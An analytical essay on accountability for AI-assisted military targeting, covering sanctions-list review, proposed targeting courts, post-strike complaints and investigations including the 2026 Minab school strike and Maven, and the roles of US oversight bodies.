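The United Nations keeps a sanctions list for the Islamic State (ISIL) and al-Qaeda, and member states must freeze the assets of everyone on it. The UN publishes the names with a summary of the reasons and, within three working days, notifies the countries where the people live or hold citizenship, according to the Charity & Security Network. In 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal, according to the United Nations. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, puts the case to the person seeking removal and sends a recommendation to the Security Council's sanctions committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after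 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the matter to the Security Council.

Governments can show the Ombudsperson secret evidence, but no one can force them to, and the person on the list doesn't see it without the government's consent. Even so, by 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases and granted 71 of the requests, removing 66 individuals and 28 organisations from the list (United Nations, 2024). That 70 percent doesn't measure how often the list is wrong, because only some people apply, and some of those who succeed may have belonged on the list once and changed since.

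The *Kadi* judgments helped bring this about. The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets as a result. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had received no reasons for it and had no effective way to contest it. The court accepted that the EU could not warn him beforehand, since he could have moved the money, but ruled that the EU had to give him reasons at the time or soon afterwards. The EU then sent him a short summary and kept the freeze in place, and in 2013 the court ruled for him again. By then the UN had taken him off its list after a review by the Ombudsperson.

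The 2013 judgment lets the authorities show secret evidence to the court and withhold it from the person affected, but the judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons has a factual basis. If the authorities won't or can't produce the evidence, the judges decide without it. The EU lost this way because it had relied on the UN's summary. In Collyer's 2019 ruling, the government's secrecy instead worked against the person suing.

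The American no-fly list used to work much like the target list. A traveller could complain, but the reply neither confirmed nor denied that she was on it. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal judge in Oregon held that this violated the constitutional rights of 13 Americans who couldn't fly. That October the government told seven of them that they were not on the list, but the results of a lawsuit don't show how often ordinary complaints succeed. Under the revised procedure, Americans who have been refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list and respond in writing. They may get an unclassified summary of the reasons, but the government can leave out most of the evidence or give no reasons.

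A hearing can also expose simple errors. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, went on the no-fly list in 2004 because an FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes. She learned this only after about eight years of litigation, during which the government repeatedly claimed secrecy. An analyst rechecking intelligence reports might never have noticed the mistake, because it was on the form.

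All these systems act first and hear the person later. That is tolerable for a bank account or a flight, although eight years is far too long, but an army can't hear an appeal from someone it has already killed. It could borrow the older, weaker no-fly procedure. An office separate from the targeting staff could accept information from anyone who fears being on a list, through a lawyer or an aid group if that is safer, and add it to the person's file, if there is one, without revealing whether the file exists. The Oregon judge found such silence inadequate for air travel, but this procedure may be the most that secrecy allows for targeting. Fighters would also send in false stories, so analysts would have to check each claim, and an auditor with security clearance would have to confirm that somebody had read it.

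### A court to approve names

After al-Aulaqi's death, some American lawyers and politicians proposed a secret court to review targets, modelled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea in February 2013, but Congress has not created such a court. In the usual version, officials would bring a named person's file to a judge, who would decide whether the evidence justified adding that person to the target list. The military would still choose when and how to strike. This division avoids much of the problem of real-time review, because a judge can take several weeks to consider whether a man belongs to al-Qaeda.

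Opponents doubt that judges are competent to review strikes in advance. Bates stressed that judges have no intelligence sources of their own and no standards for measuring a threat. But judges have used classified evidence to decide whether prisoners at Guantánamo Bay belonged to al-Qaeda, which is close to the question they would face here. Bates said those cases were different because they concern a detention that has already happened. His point is stronger for deciding whether a threat is imminent, which can change within hours, than for deciding whether someone belongs to a group. James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, objected in the *Washington Post* on other grounds, arguing that American judges exist to settle disputes between opposing parties, not to approve government policy.

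A targeting court would hear only one party, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually does. From 1979 to 2012, that court turned down 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that officials withdraw or change weak applications before a ruling, and its presiding judge reported that about 24 percent were substantively changed over three months in 2013. But judges can't correct errors they don't know about. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which judges had approved. A special advocate could challenge the government's evidence in a targeting court, but she couldn't ask the target to explain it.

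Some critics fear that approval by such a court could make killing someone on a secret list look like carrying out a sentence after a fair trial. Officers might also check less carefully if they believed the court had already done so. Supporters reply that the killings go ahead anyway, and that approval by officials alone also makes them look legal. A court would at least produce written decisions and a count of refusals, which legislators could examine. I think the worry about careless officers is more serious, because carelessness would make wrongful strikes more likely, not just harder to criticise.

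Such a court could review dozens of names a year, perhaps hundreds, but not a list as long as Lavender's. It could instead review the method. Since 2008 the surveillance court has approved procedures each year for monitoring foreigners abroad, without approving each person monitored. A targeting court could likewise examine the software's criteria, the definition of a fighter and the tested error rate before an army used a list. Judges would then have asked some of the right questions about Lavender, but the army would still have had a duty to verify each person.

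### An official who argues the other side

In 2013, Neal Katyal, a former acting US solicitor general, proposed an alternative to a special court in the *New York Times*. Lawyers inside the executive branch would argue for and against each target before a panel of the president's senior security advisers. The president could overrule the panel but would have to explain himself to Congress. In May of that year, President Obama said a special court raised serious constitutional issues. He thought an oversight board within the executive branch might avoid them but add bureaucracy without winning much public confidence.

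An internal advocate can work as fast as the rest of the staff, without notifying the target or giving outsiders clearance. She could look for the innocent explanation the target would have given. In a case like Zaidan's, she would ask what jobs produce such a pattern of calls and travel, then have analysts rerun the software without the calls a reporter makes to his sources. She still couldn't supply facts that only the target knows.

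The weak point of having a devil's advocate argue against a strike is her independence. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit to challenge accepted views since the surprise attack of 1973. Its head reportedly sent several warnings in the weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023, and his superiors did not act on them. An advocate who can only write memos may therefore achieve little. She should be able to delay a strike on a deliberate target until a more senior commander has answered her objections in writing, and the officers who want the strike should have no say over her promotion.

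If advocates worked at the pace suggested earlier for reviewers, 12 files per shift, covering 1,000 targets a day would take another 84 people. An army would probably have to assign advocates only to cases involving named people or the riskiest buildings, and to a random sample of the rest. It could also test an advocate by adding false nominations to her files, as it might for other reviewers. If she rarely wins an argument, the real nominations may be good, but if she also loses most of the arguments over the false ones, the army is not listening to her.

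## Complaints, investigations and courts after a strike

After a strike, hearing from the people affected can no longer warn the target, which was the main reason for not hearing from them beforehand. Survivors may also know things the targeting staff did not, such as who was asleep in the house. But they often can't tell whose aircraft dropped the bomb, let alone whether software nominated the building. The armed force that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence about why it happened, and usually also receives the complaint.

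### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose an American strike hits the warehouse after it has become a clinic, and a nurse dies. Her family's complaint would go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Where the claim can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | The family, an aid group or a journalist reports the death, or the military notices it | Nobody reports it, or the report lacks a date and an exact place |
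| Credibility assessment | Staff look for a matching strike, then decide whether it more likely than not harmed civilians | They find no matching strike, or the video shows no civilians |
| Investigation | A commander may appoint an officer to find out what went wrong | The commander considers the assessment sufficient |
| Finding | A senior officer accepts, changes or rejects the conclusions | The finding stays secret or blames nobody |
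| Payment or discipline | Commanders may offer money or punish someone | They can decline to do either |

The credibility assessment establishes only whether an American strike harmed civilians. The nurse's family could succeed at that stage without anyone recording that the building's label was two years out of date, or that software had put the building on the list.

The best-known set of files comes from the air war against the Islamic State. In December 2021, the *New York Times* published a review by the reporter Azmat Khan of 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible, about one in six. Investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments, and no file contained a finding of wrongdoing or a record of disciplinary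 action.

Some of the rejected reports were probably mistaken or concerned bombs dropped by Iraqi, Syrian or Russian aircraft, which were flying in the same war. But Khan's visits suggest that the reviewers also missed real errors. The military attributed 4 percent of cases in its own assessments to mistaking civilians for fighters, while such mistakes were a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the sites she visited. Her sites were not a random sample, so 17 percent is not an error rate for the whole campaign. But it shows how much an investigator can learn by visiting a site and talking to people, which the military almost never did.

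A family has no right to money even if the military accepts its claim. The American statute that compensates foreigners for damage by US forces does not cover combat. A commander can offer a condolence payment without admitting fault. Congress authorised up to $3 million for such payments in 2020, and the Pentagon reported that it had paid none of it. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed. It disciplined 16 people over that attack, without criminal charges, and nobody over the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

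### The civilian-harm action plan

In January 2022, a month after the *Times* review, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to prevent civilian harm and respond to it better. The Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. It had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, the last of which were due by September 30, 2025. Several actions would have improved the complaint process directly by creating a shared data platform for reports of harm, teams to assess them and common procedures for investigations. Others applied earlier in the targeting cycle, such as learning more about the civilians around a target and training "red teams" to look for mistaken identifications.

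The Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline, according to an evaluation published on May 13 (DoD Inspector General, 2026). It had made progress until February 2025, creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hiring specialists, and issuing a department-wide policy on civilian harm. The evaluation's main text rates seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete as of that month, while its appendix lists six and five. By July 2025, the inspectors considered all 11 at risk.

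Some of the delay came from bad management. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, over two years into the plan. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to shrink or close the center. The Army also proposed to scrap the plan and the policy behind it.

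The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, but much of the department acted as though he had accepted them. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army ended funding for the data platform. By March 2025, one combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a particular field, had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties. Without the platform, there is no common place to record which strikes harmed civilians and why, so a pattern of errors by one targeting program would be harder to notice. The platform may not have been a great loss in its existing state, since the inspectors describe it in one place as on track for first use in October 2025 and in another as still unusable in tests.

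The DoD Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm. The plan had called for a standard list of questions and sources to consider. That list would have been a good place to require staff to record whether software had nominated the target, which version they had used and how old its data were. The Joint Staff had also not defined how certain an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified, which makes a program's score of, say, 94 percent hard to interpret.

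The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff help commands apply lessons from past incidents more quickly, and that the policy office plan how the department would comply with two federal laws on civilian harm. Both recommendations remained unresolved. The Joint Staff replied that rushing the lessons could make them worse. The policy chief, Elbridge Colby, considered a compliance plan unnecessary because the department had appointed the official whom one law requires and the center still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that both laws also require specific work, such as investigating allegations by uniform standards. Their argument is stronger, because having an official and a staffed office does not show that this work is being done. Policy officials also denied the inspectors access to the department's tracking tool, so they had to judge progress without it.

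The inspectors finished gathering evidence in September 2025, so their evaluation can't show whether the cuts contributed to any strike in 2026.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city of about 80,000 people. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead: 120 of the school's 403 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other accounts put the number of children killed at 123 or more, and Iranian state media give a total of 168 dead. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that no final count has been agreed.

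The American government has said little about the strike on the record and has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, connected the damage to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, ABC Color reports. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

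The fullest official finding comes from the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts. On September 17 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school and that the strike was a war crime. The mission found that the school was clearly recognisable as a civilian building, with no evidence of military use. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the naval compound next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had failed to update its intelligence and verify the target, and had acted recklessly because it knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

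The White House and the State Department rejected the report and attacked the Human Rights Council, from which the United States has withdrawn. Their replies, as Gulf News quotes them, do not address the evidence about the school. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in a separate crackdown on protesters, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as speaking for Tehran. But its standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than proof at a criminal trial, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this war crime. Satellite images and witnesses can establish that the target was civilian but not what American officers knew, so the mission's conclusion about the officers is weaker.

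### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Most of what the public knows about the inside of the American targeting process comes from anonymous sources. The main account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

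The earliest failure they described was in the data. Years before, intelligence staff had correctly identified the site as part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

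Staff then rushed to prepare the opening attack, which the administration wanted to be overwhelming. American and allied forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff had entered the school site, with its old label, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the review.

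The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to expect more from such software than the contract promises.

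Palantir's answer may be correct under its contract, but it doesn't settle whether the program was safe to use this way. If a screen displays a nine-year-old label as prominently as one from yesterday, a hurried officer could easily assume that someone has checked it. A software maker can't prevent every misreading, but it can add a warning to old labels. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors, and the function has already found some, according to a person familiar with the work.

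Finally, nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The officials blamed staff cuts and a decision to leave these teams out of the planning. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten to one. Such a review was not required but had become routine. It might have caught the mistake, since the teams' work includes mapping the civilians around a target, but one specialist could not have examined 1,000 targets in the time available.

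Other reports add claims that are harder to assess. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. If this is true, the commanders deserve more of the blame and the software less, because the system flagged the problem. Press TV has an obvious interest in presenting the strike that way, so the claim needs support from the investigation. NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026) reports that a former CIA director said in November he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. A person can make the final decision and still trust the software too much, so his remark does not refute the reports of overreliance on AI, although NDTV treats it as a rebuttal.

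The UN mission and the anonymous officials also describe the intelligence differently. The mission says the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials emphasised the outdated label. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building that their database listed as military. But they suggest different mistakes. Better record-keeping would have corrected the old label, but not necessarily a false report about the commander from a current source.

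### What Maven contributed

The phrase "overreliance on AI" covers several ways Maven could have contributed to the strike, so an investigator trying to determine its role would have to distinguish between them.

| Possible contribution | What unnamed officials say | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven passed on a wrong label | The site entered Maven with its old classification | The database entry and its history of changes |
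| Maven made the site a higher priority | The site emerged as a recommended target for day one | The site's ranking with the old label and with a corrected one |
| Staff trusted Maven to catch old data | Some expected it to flag such problems | What the screen displayed, the training they had received, and interviews |
| Maven left less time for review | Work that took hours took minutes | Times of each check and approval, compared with those for other targets |

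If a paper list had carried the same wrong label, the staff would still have started with the wrong target, so Maven probably did not cause the original error. But with a paper list, they might have prepared fewer targets that day and spent longer on each. On the officials' account, Maven may therefore have contributed most to speed and misplaced confidence, which a test of its accuracy would not measure.

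Investigators could restore the Minab file as it stood on February 27 and run Palantir's new function on it. If the function flagged the school, they would know that software could have caught the mistake with the information then available. If it did not, perhaps because the 2019 note was still in a separate system, the missing connection between databases would be the likely cause. The military would learn what to repair from either result, but not from a finding of "human error" or "AI error."

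The UN mission could not do any of this because it had no access to Maven's records. It could establish what the missiles hit from images, witnesses and the pattern of damage. The Pentagon's investigators presumably have that access, but the Pentagon has not published their report, so it is not known whether they have run such a comparison.

### The unpublished report

Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the school strike in Iran. A full investigation began that month. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it did not disclose them. CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem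 Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

By autumn, unnamed officials were saying that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that there were no updates to announce. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran the week before.

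The elections took place on November 3. On November 27, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. This fits the anonymous account of a delay but doesn't prove that the election was the reason, since the report has remained secret since then.

Congress may require the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. A provision introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. Its serious weaknesses are that the 30 days don't begin until the Pentagon considers the investigation complete, and that the committee would not have to publish what it receives. The Senate's draft would compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on the final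 bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027. The lawmakers asking for the report will then have more power to demand it.

The Pentagon can share such findings when it wants to. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, the day after the Minab strike. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of the soldiers' families on its investigation, and one briefing lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army had not published that report either, and relatives were frustrated that it held so few people accountable, but they could question a general in person.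 The parents in Minab have had no comparable meeting. One of them told EFE he wanted to know how a country with the best satellites and missiles had attacked a school.

### Where the families can sue

Relatives of the Minab victims are seeking compensation from the United States in a civil suit in Tehran, where the court held its first hearing on November 24. Iran's government also claims to have begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Iranian television. The government is considering a complaint to the International Criminal Court as well.

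An Iranian court can award damages, but it can't make the United States pay or hand over Maven's logs. European courts will probably refuse to hear a claim against the American state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Germany and Italy over Nazi crimes, that states are immune from foreign civil suits over what their forces do in an armed conflict. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept that court's jurisdiction for the period of the war, but this would expose its own officials to possible prosecution.

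American courts have access to American evidence but rarely examine it. Federal law generally bars damages claims over combat, and the courts apply the political question doctrine after a strike as well as before one. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 American drone strike. One, a cleric, had preached against al-Qaeda. The family had asked the court only to declare the strike unlawful. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the suit had to fail but wrote separately that the other checks on such strikes were not working.

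### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a petition against the country's policy of targeted killings. The court neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole. It held that the army could attack a civilian who was taking a direct part in hostilities only if it had well-founded information about his identity and role, could not reasonably arrest him instead, and kept the harm to bystanders proportionate. It also required an independent investigation after such an attack, covering how precisely the army had identified the target, and said the state should compensate innocent victims in appropriate cases.

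An investigator who followed this judgment could hardly ignore the software. To decide how precisely the army had identified a man Lavender had marked, she could set aside his score and ask whether the remaining evidence would have justified the attack. If not, the army had relied on the software to identify him, whatever its written procedure required.

Investigations have been slow, and insiders have partly run them. In 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and 13 civilians. The government set up a commission in 2008, which reported in 2011. A retired Supreme Court judge eventually chaired it, but the other two members came from the army and the security service. The commission found that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence about who was nearby, and saw no grounds for criminal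 charges.

The commission took about three years to examine a single attack on a well-known man, and no state could spend that long on every strike in a large war. The IDF can investigate much faster. In April 2024 it dismissed two officers four days after its strikes killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen. But the army's own fact-finding body conducted the inquiry, so the inquiry did not meet the court's demand for independence.

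### *Hanan v. Germany*

The European Court of Human Rights considered what a proper investigation requires in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander in Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. An informant had repeatedly told German soldiers by phone that only insurgents were at the tankers. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians who had come for free fuel. Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8, were among the dead.

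German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010. They concluded that Klein had believed he was attacking only fighters, so he lacked the intent the crime required. Germany made payments of $5,000 to victims' families without accepting liability, and its courts rejected claims for more. Hanan complained to the European court that the investigation had been inadequate.

The court ruled that it could hear his case. The judges held that Germany owed him an effective investigation even though his sons had died in Afghanistan, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers for what they did there. But they found that Germany had met this duty. Prosecutors had established the cause of the deaths and the reasons for Klein's decision, and a parliamentary inquiry had examined the strike in public.

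This would be a poor way to find a fault in software. If a program, rather than an informant, had told Klein that everyone at the tankers was a fighter, the prosecutors would still have had to decide what he believed, and his trust in the program could have helped to clear him. They would have had little reason to find out how often it mistook villagers for insurgents. A criminal investigation rightly concentrates on the suspect's state of mind, since nobody should go to prison for an honest mistake. But it leaves others to find the cause of that mistake, and the program might be in use again the next night.

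The prosecutors in this case could reconstruct the decision because they had the aircraft's video, the radio traffic and a small number of people to question about the informant. If the officer had relied on a targeting program, they would have needed its logs. If a state may close a case because an officer reasonably trusted a program, it should at least have to show the output the program gave him.

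### Hawija and the burden of proof

The Dutch government did not publicly confirm that its aircraft had bombed Hawija until November 2019, more than four years after the attack. In 2015 it had told parliament that it knew of no civilian casualties. After confirming its role, it spent a little over €4 million on community projects in the area but paid nothing to individual victims. Survivors sued the Dutch state in The Hague for compensation. The state maintains that the attack was lawful given the information its forces had at the time.

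That defence shows how an alliance can prevent anyone from being held responsible. The Dutch relied on American intelligence that the Sorgdrager committee could not fully see, so neither the committee nor a Dutch judge could have determined what any American targeting program contributed. A Dutch court can order its own government, but not the Pentagon, to produce documents.

However, a court can sometimes rule against a state without knowing exactly what went wrong. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled on another Dutch attack, the bombing of a walled family compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in June 2007. The state claimed that Taliban fighters had been using the compound, but the court found that the state had not provided enough evidence to treat it as a military target, because the reports of enemy fire from there were many hours old. It held the bombing unlawful and the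 state liable for the harm.

In the Chora family's case, the Dutch state had to justify its choice of target, and it lost because it could not. The family did not have to prove why Dutch forces had made a mistake. The same approach would work for a target nominated by software. An army that could produce only a score and an old label would probably lose, even if nobody could explain the model, so it would have a strong reason to keep better records before the next strike. But an army could also lose a case about a lawful attack because it had promised to protect the informant or ally who supplied its best evidence. A judge could reduce that risk by examining the evidence in a closed hearing, unless the ally refused to let her see it.

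## Regulators, inspectors general and legislatures

A court usually examines one strike, often years afterwards, whereas a regulator could examine the software behind thousands of strikes while an army was still using it, without waiting for a family to sue. Civil aviation is regulated this way. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, regulators around the world grounded the model. The American regulator did not let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

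No country seems to have a regulator with that kind of power over targeting software. In the United States, several bodies each do part of the job.

### What a regulator needs

An effective regulator needs independence, so that the people who want a system in service can't dismiss the regulator, overrule it or cut its budget. It needs access to files, logs and software without asking permission each time, and enough expertise to test a model and understand how a targeting staff uses it. It also needs the power to stop a system, since an army in the middle of a campaign can easily ignore advice. Finally, it has to publish enough for outsiders to tell whether it is doing its job.

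Formal powers aren't enough to make oversight effective. The American aviation regulator had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, and it grounded the model later than most other countries did.

The table gives rough scores for five American bodies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The inspector general is the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The operational test office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's AI office writes guidance on AI and promotes its use. Congress's defence committees write the annual defence bill.

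| Body | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to stop use | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Strong | Partial; weaker for intelligence | Partial | None | Strong, apart from sensitive material |
| Inspector general | Partial; the president can dismiss him | Strong, unless the Secretary blocks a review | Partial | None | Partial |
| Operational test office | Partial; reports to the Secretary and Congress | Strong for programs it oversees | Strong, but with half the staff since 2025 | Indirect; can delay full production of major weapons | Partial |
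| AI office | Weak; it also promotes AI | Strong | Strong | Weak; other offices run most systems | Weak |
| Defence committees | Strong | Partial; depends on what the Pentagon hands over | Weak | Strong in law, but slow | Partial |

None of the five scores well in every column. The most independent bodies know the least about the software, and the office that knows it best has a stake in its success.

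### GAO's review of responsible AI

GAO published its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon on October 14, 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department about ten AI projects, out of the 378 uses the department had reported. The projects included automatic target recognition, in which software picks out vehicles or other objects in sensor data.

KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This is partly reassuring, because it means those teams had looked for risks. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. This seems more serious, because the requirements determine what a contractor has to deliver, and a safeguard left out of them may be expensive to add later. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so there may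 still be time to change their requirements.

GAO found that seven of ten oversight posts were vacant and 29 of 64 efforts were unfinished. The Responsible AI Working Council had also gone a long time without meeting, and four components told GAO that joint discussion could have eased problems they ran into during the break, according to ExecutiveGov. GAO recommended a charter that would define council members' duties and set a meeting schedule. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, the Department of Defense had already told the council to adopt a charter.

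The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on the charter and on staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22. The review described the department as unlikely to fill the vacancies. In 2022 the Pentagon also accepted all seven recommendations in an earlier GAO report, including one to define who is responsible for collaboration on AI. GAO still lists that recommendation and one about the department's AI workforce as open, and is now asking Congress to consider ordering the department to act on both.

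The survey relied on officials' accounts of their own work, so it could not establish how often any of the ten projects mistakes a bus for a launcher. Ten projects are also too few to represent 378. Secrecy also limits such reviews. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities excluded classified ones, and the published version of that report omitted information the Pentagon considered sensitive. GAO has a broad legal right to agency records and can usually sue to obtain them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Those activities supply much of the evidence used in targeting.

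The Pentagon has also changed what "responsible AI" means. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy clarified that the term includes using models free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. Under that definition, the department could report progress on responsible AI by removing a safeguard from a contract.

The AI office has a conflict of interest too. It oversees responsible AI, but it also supports the Maven Smart System, and its Responsible AI Division was assigned to speed up adoption by building trust. The office's head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is getting new technology into service. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super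 Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed office to give the public more information, as its predecessor used to.

### The inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general can open a review without a request, subpoena documents and send staff into a headquarters to read classified files. GAO has to negotiate for some of that access. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, and the Secretary of Defense can block a review that would involve operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. The law requires notice to Congress when he does, which makes the power awkward to use.

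The inspector general's job is not very secure. In November 2024, an evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found the department's AI office overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delay had left other offices unsure who was in charge of what. In a statement from the Office of Inspector General, Robert Storch, then the inspector general, called the evaluation an "important first step" and expected to do more. President Trump dismissed him two months later, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

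The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) has kept working, and on May 11, 2026, it announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which had been attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. The evaluators will check whether the command followed all six phases of the cycle. Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military’s strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that they will work at the Pentagon and at the command's headquarters in Florida, and that the attacks had destroyed 58 vessels and killed at least 182 people by mid-May.

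This evaluation is close to what a targeting regulator would do. The evaluators can compare a whole series of strikes with the procedure that staff were supposed to follow, whereas a family's complaint would cover only one strike. The announced objective does not mention AI, but if staff used software to choose the boats, it should appear in the records of target development.

However, the evaluation will not consider whether the strikes were legal, according to *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Associated Press, 2026). Critics mainly object that the people on board were criminal suspects at most and that the military had no right to kill them. A staff could complete all six phases perfectly and still attack a boat it had no right to attack. The office also declined to give a timeline, to protect the integrity of its work. That is a normal precaution,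 but the strikes continued in the meantime. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another on November 30, more than six months after the evaluation began.

### Cuts at the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own new weapons. The services still run most of the tests, but the office approves the plans, watches the tests and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot normally go from limited to full production until the director has reported on whether it works.

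In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove work that duplicated the services' own testing. Some of the work probably overlapped, but some duplication was intended, because Congress set up the office to provide a second opinion from people who would not suffer if a program failed.

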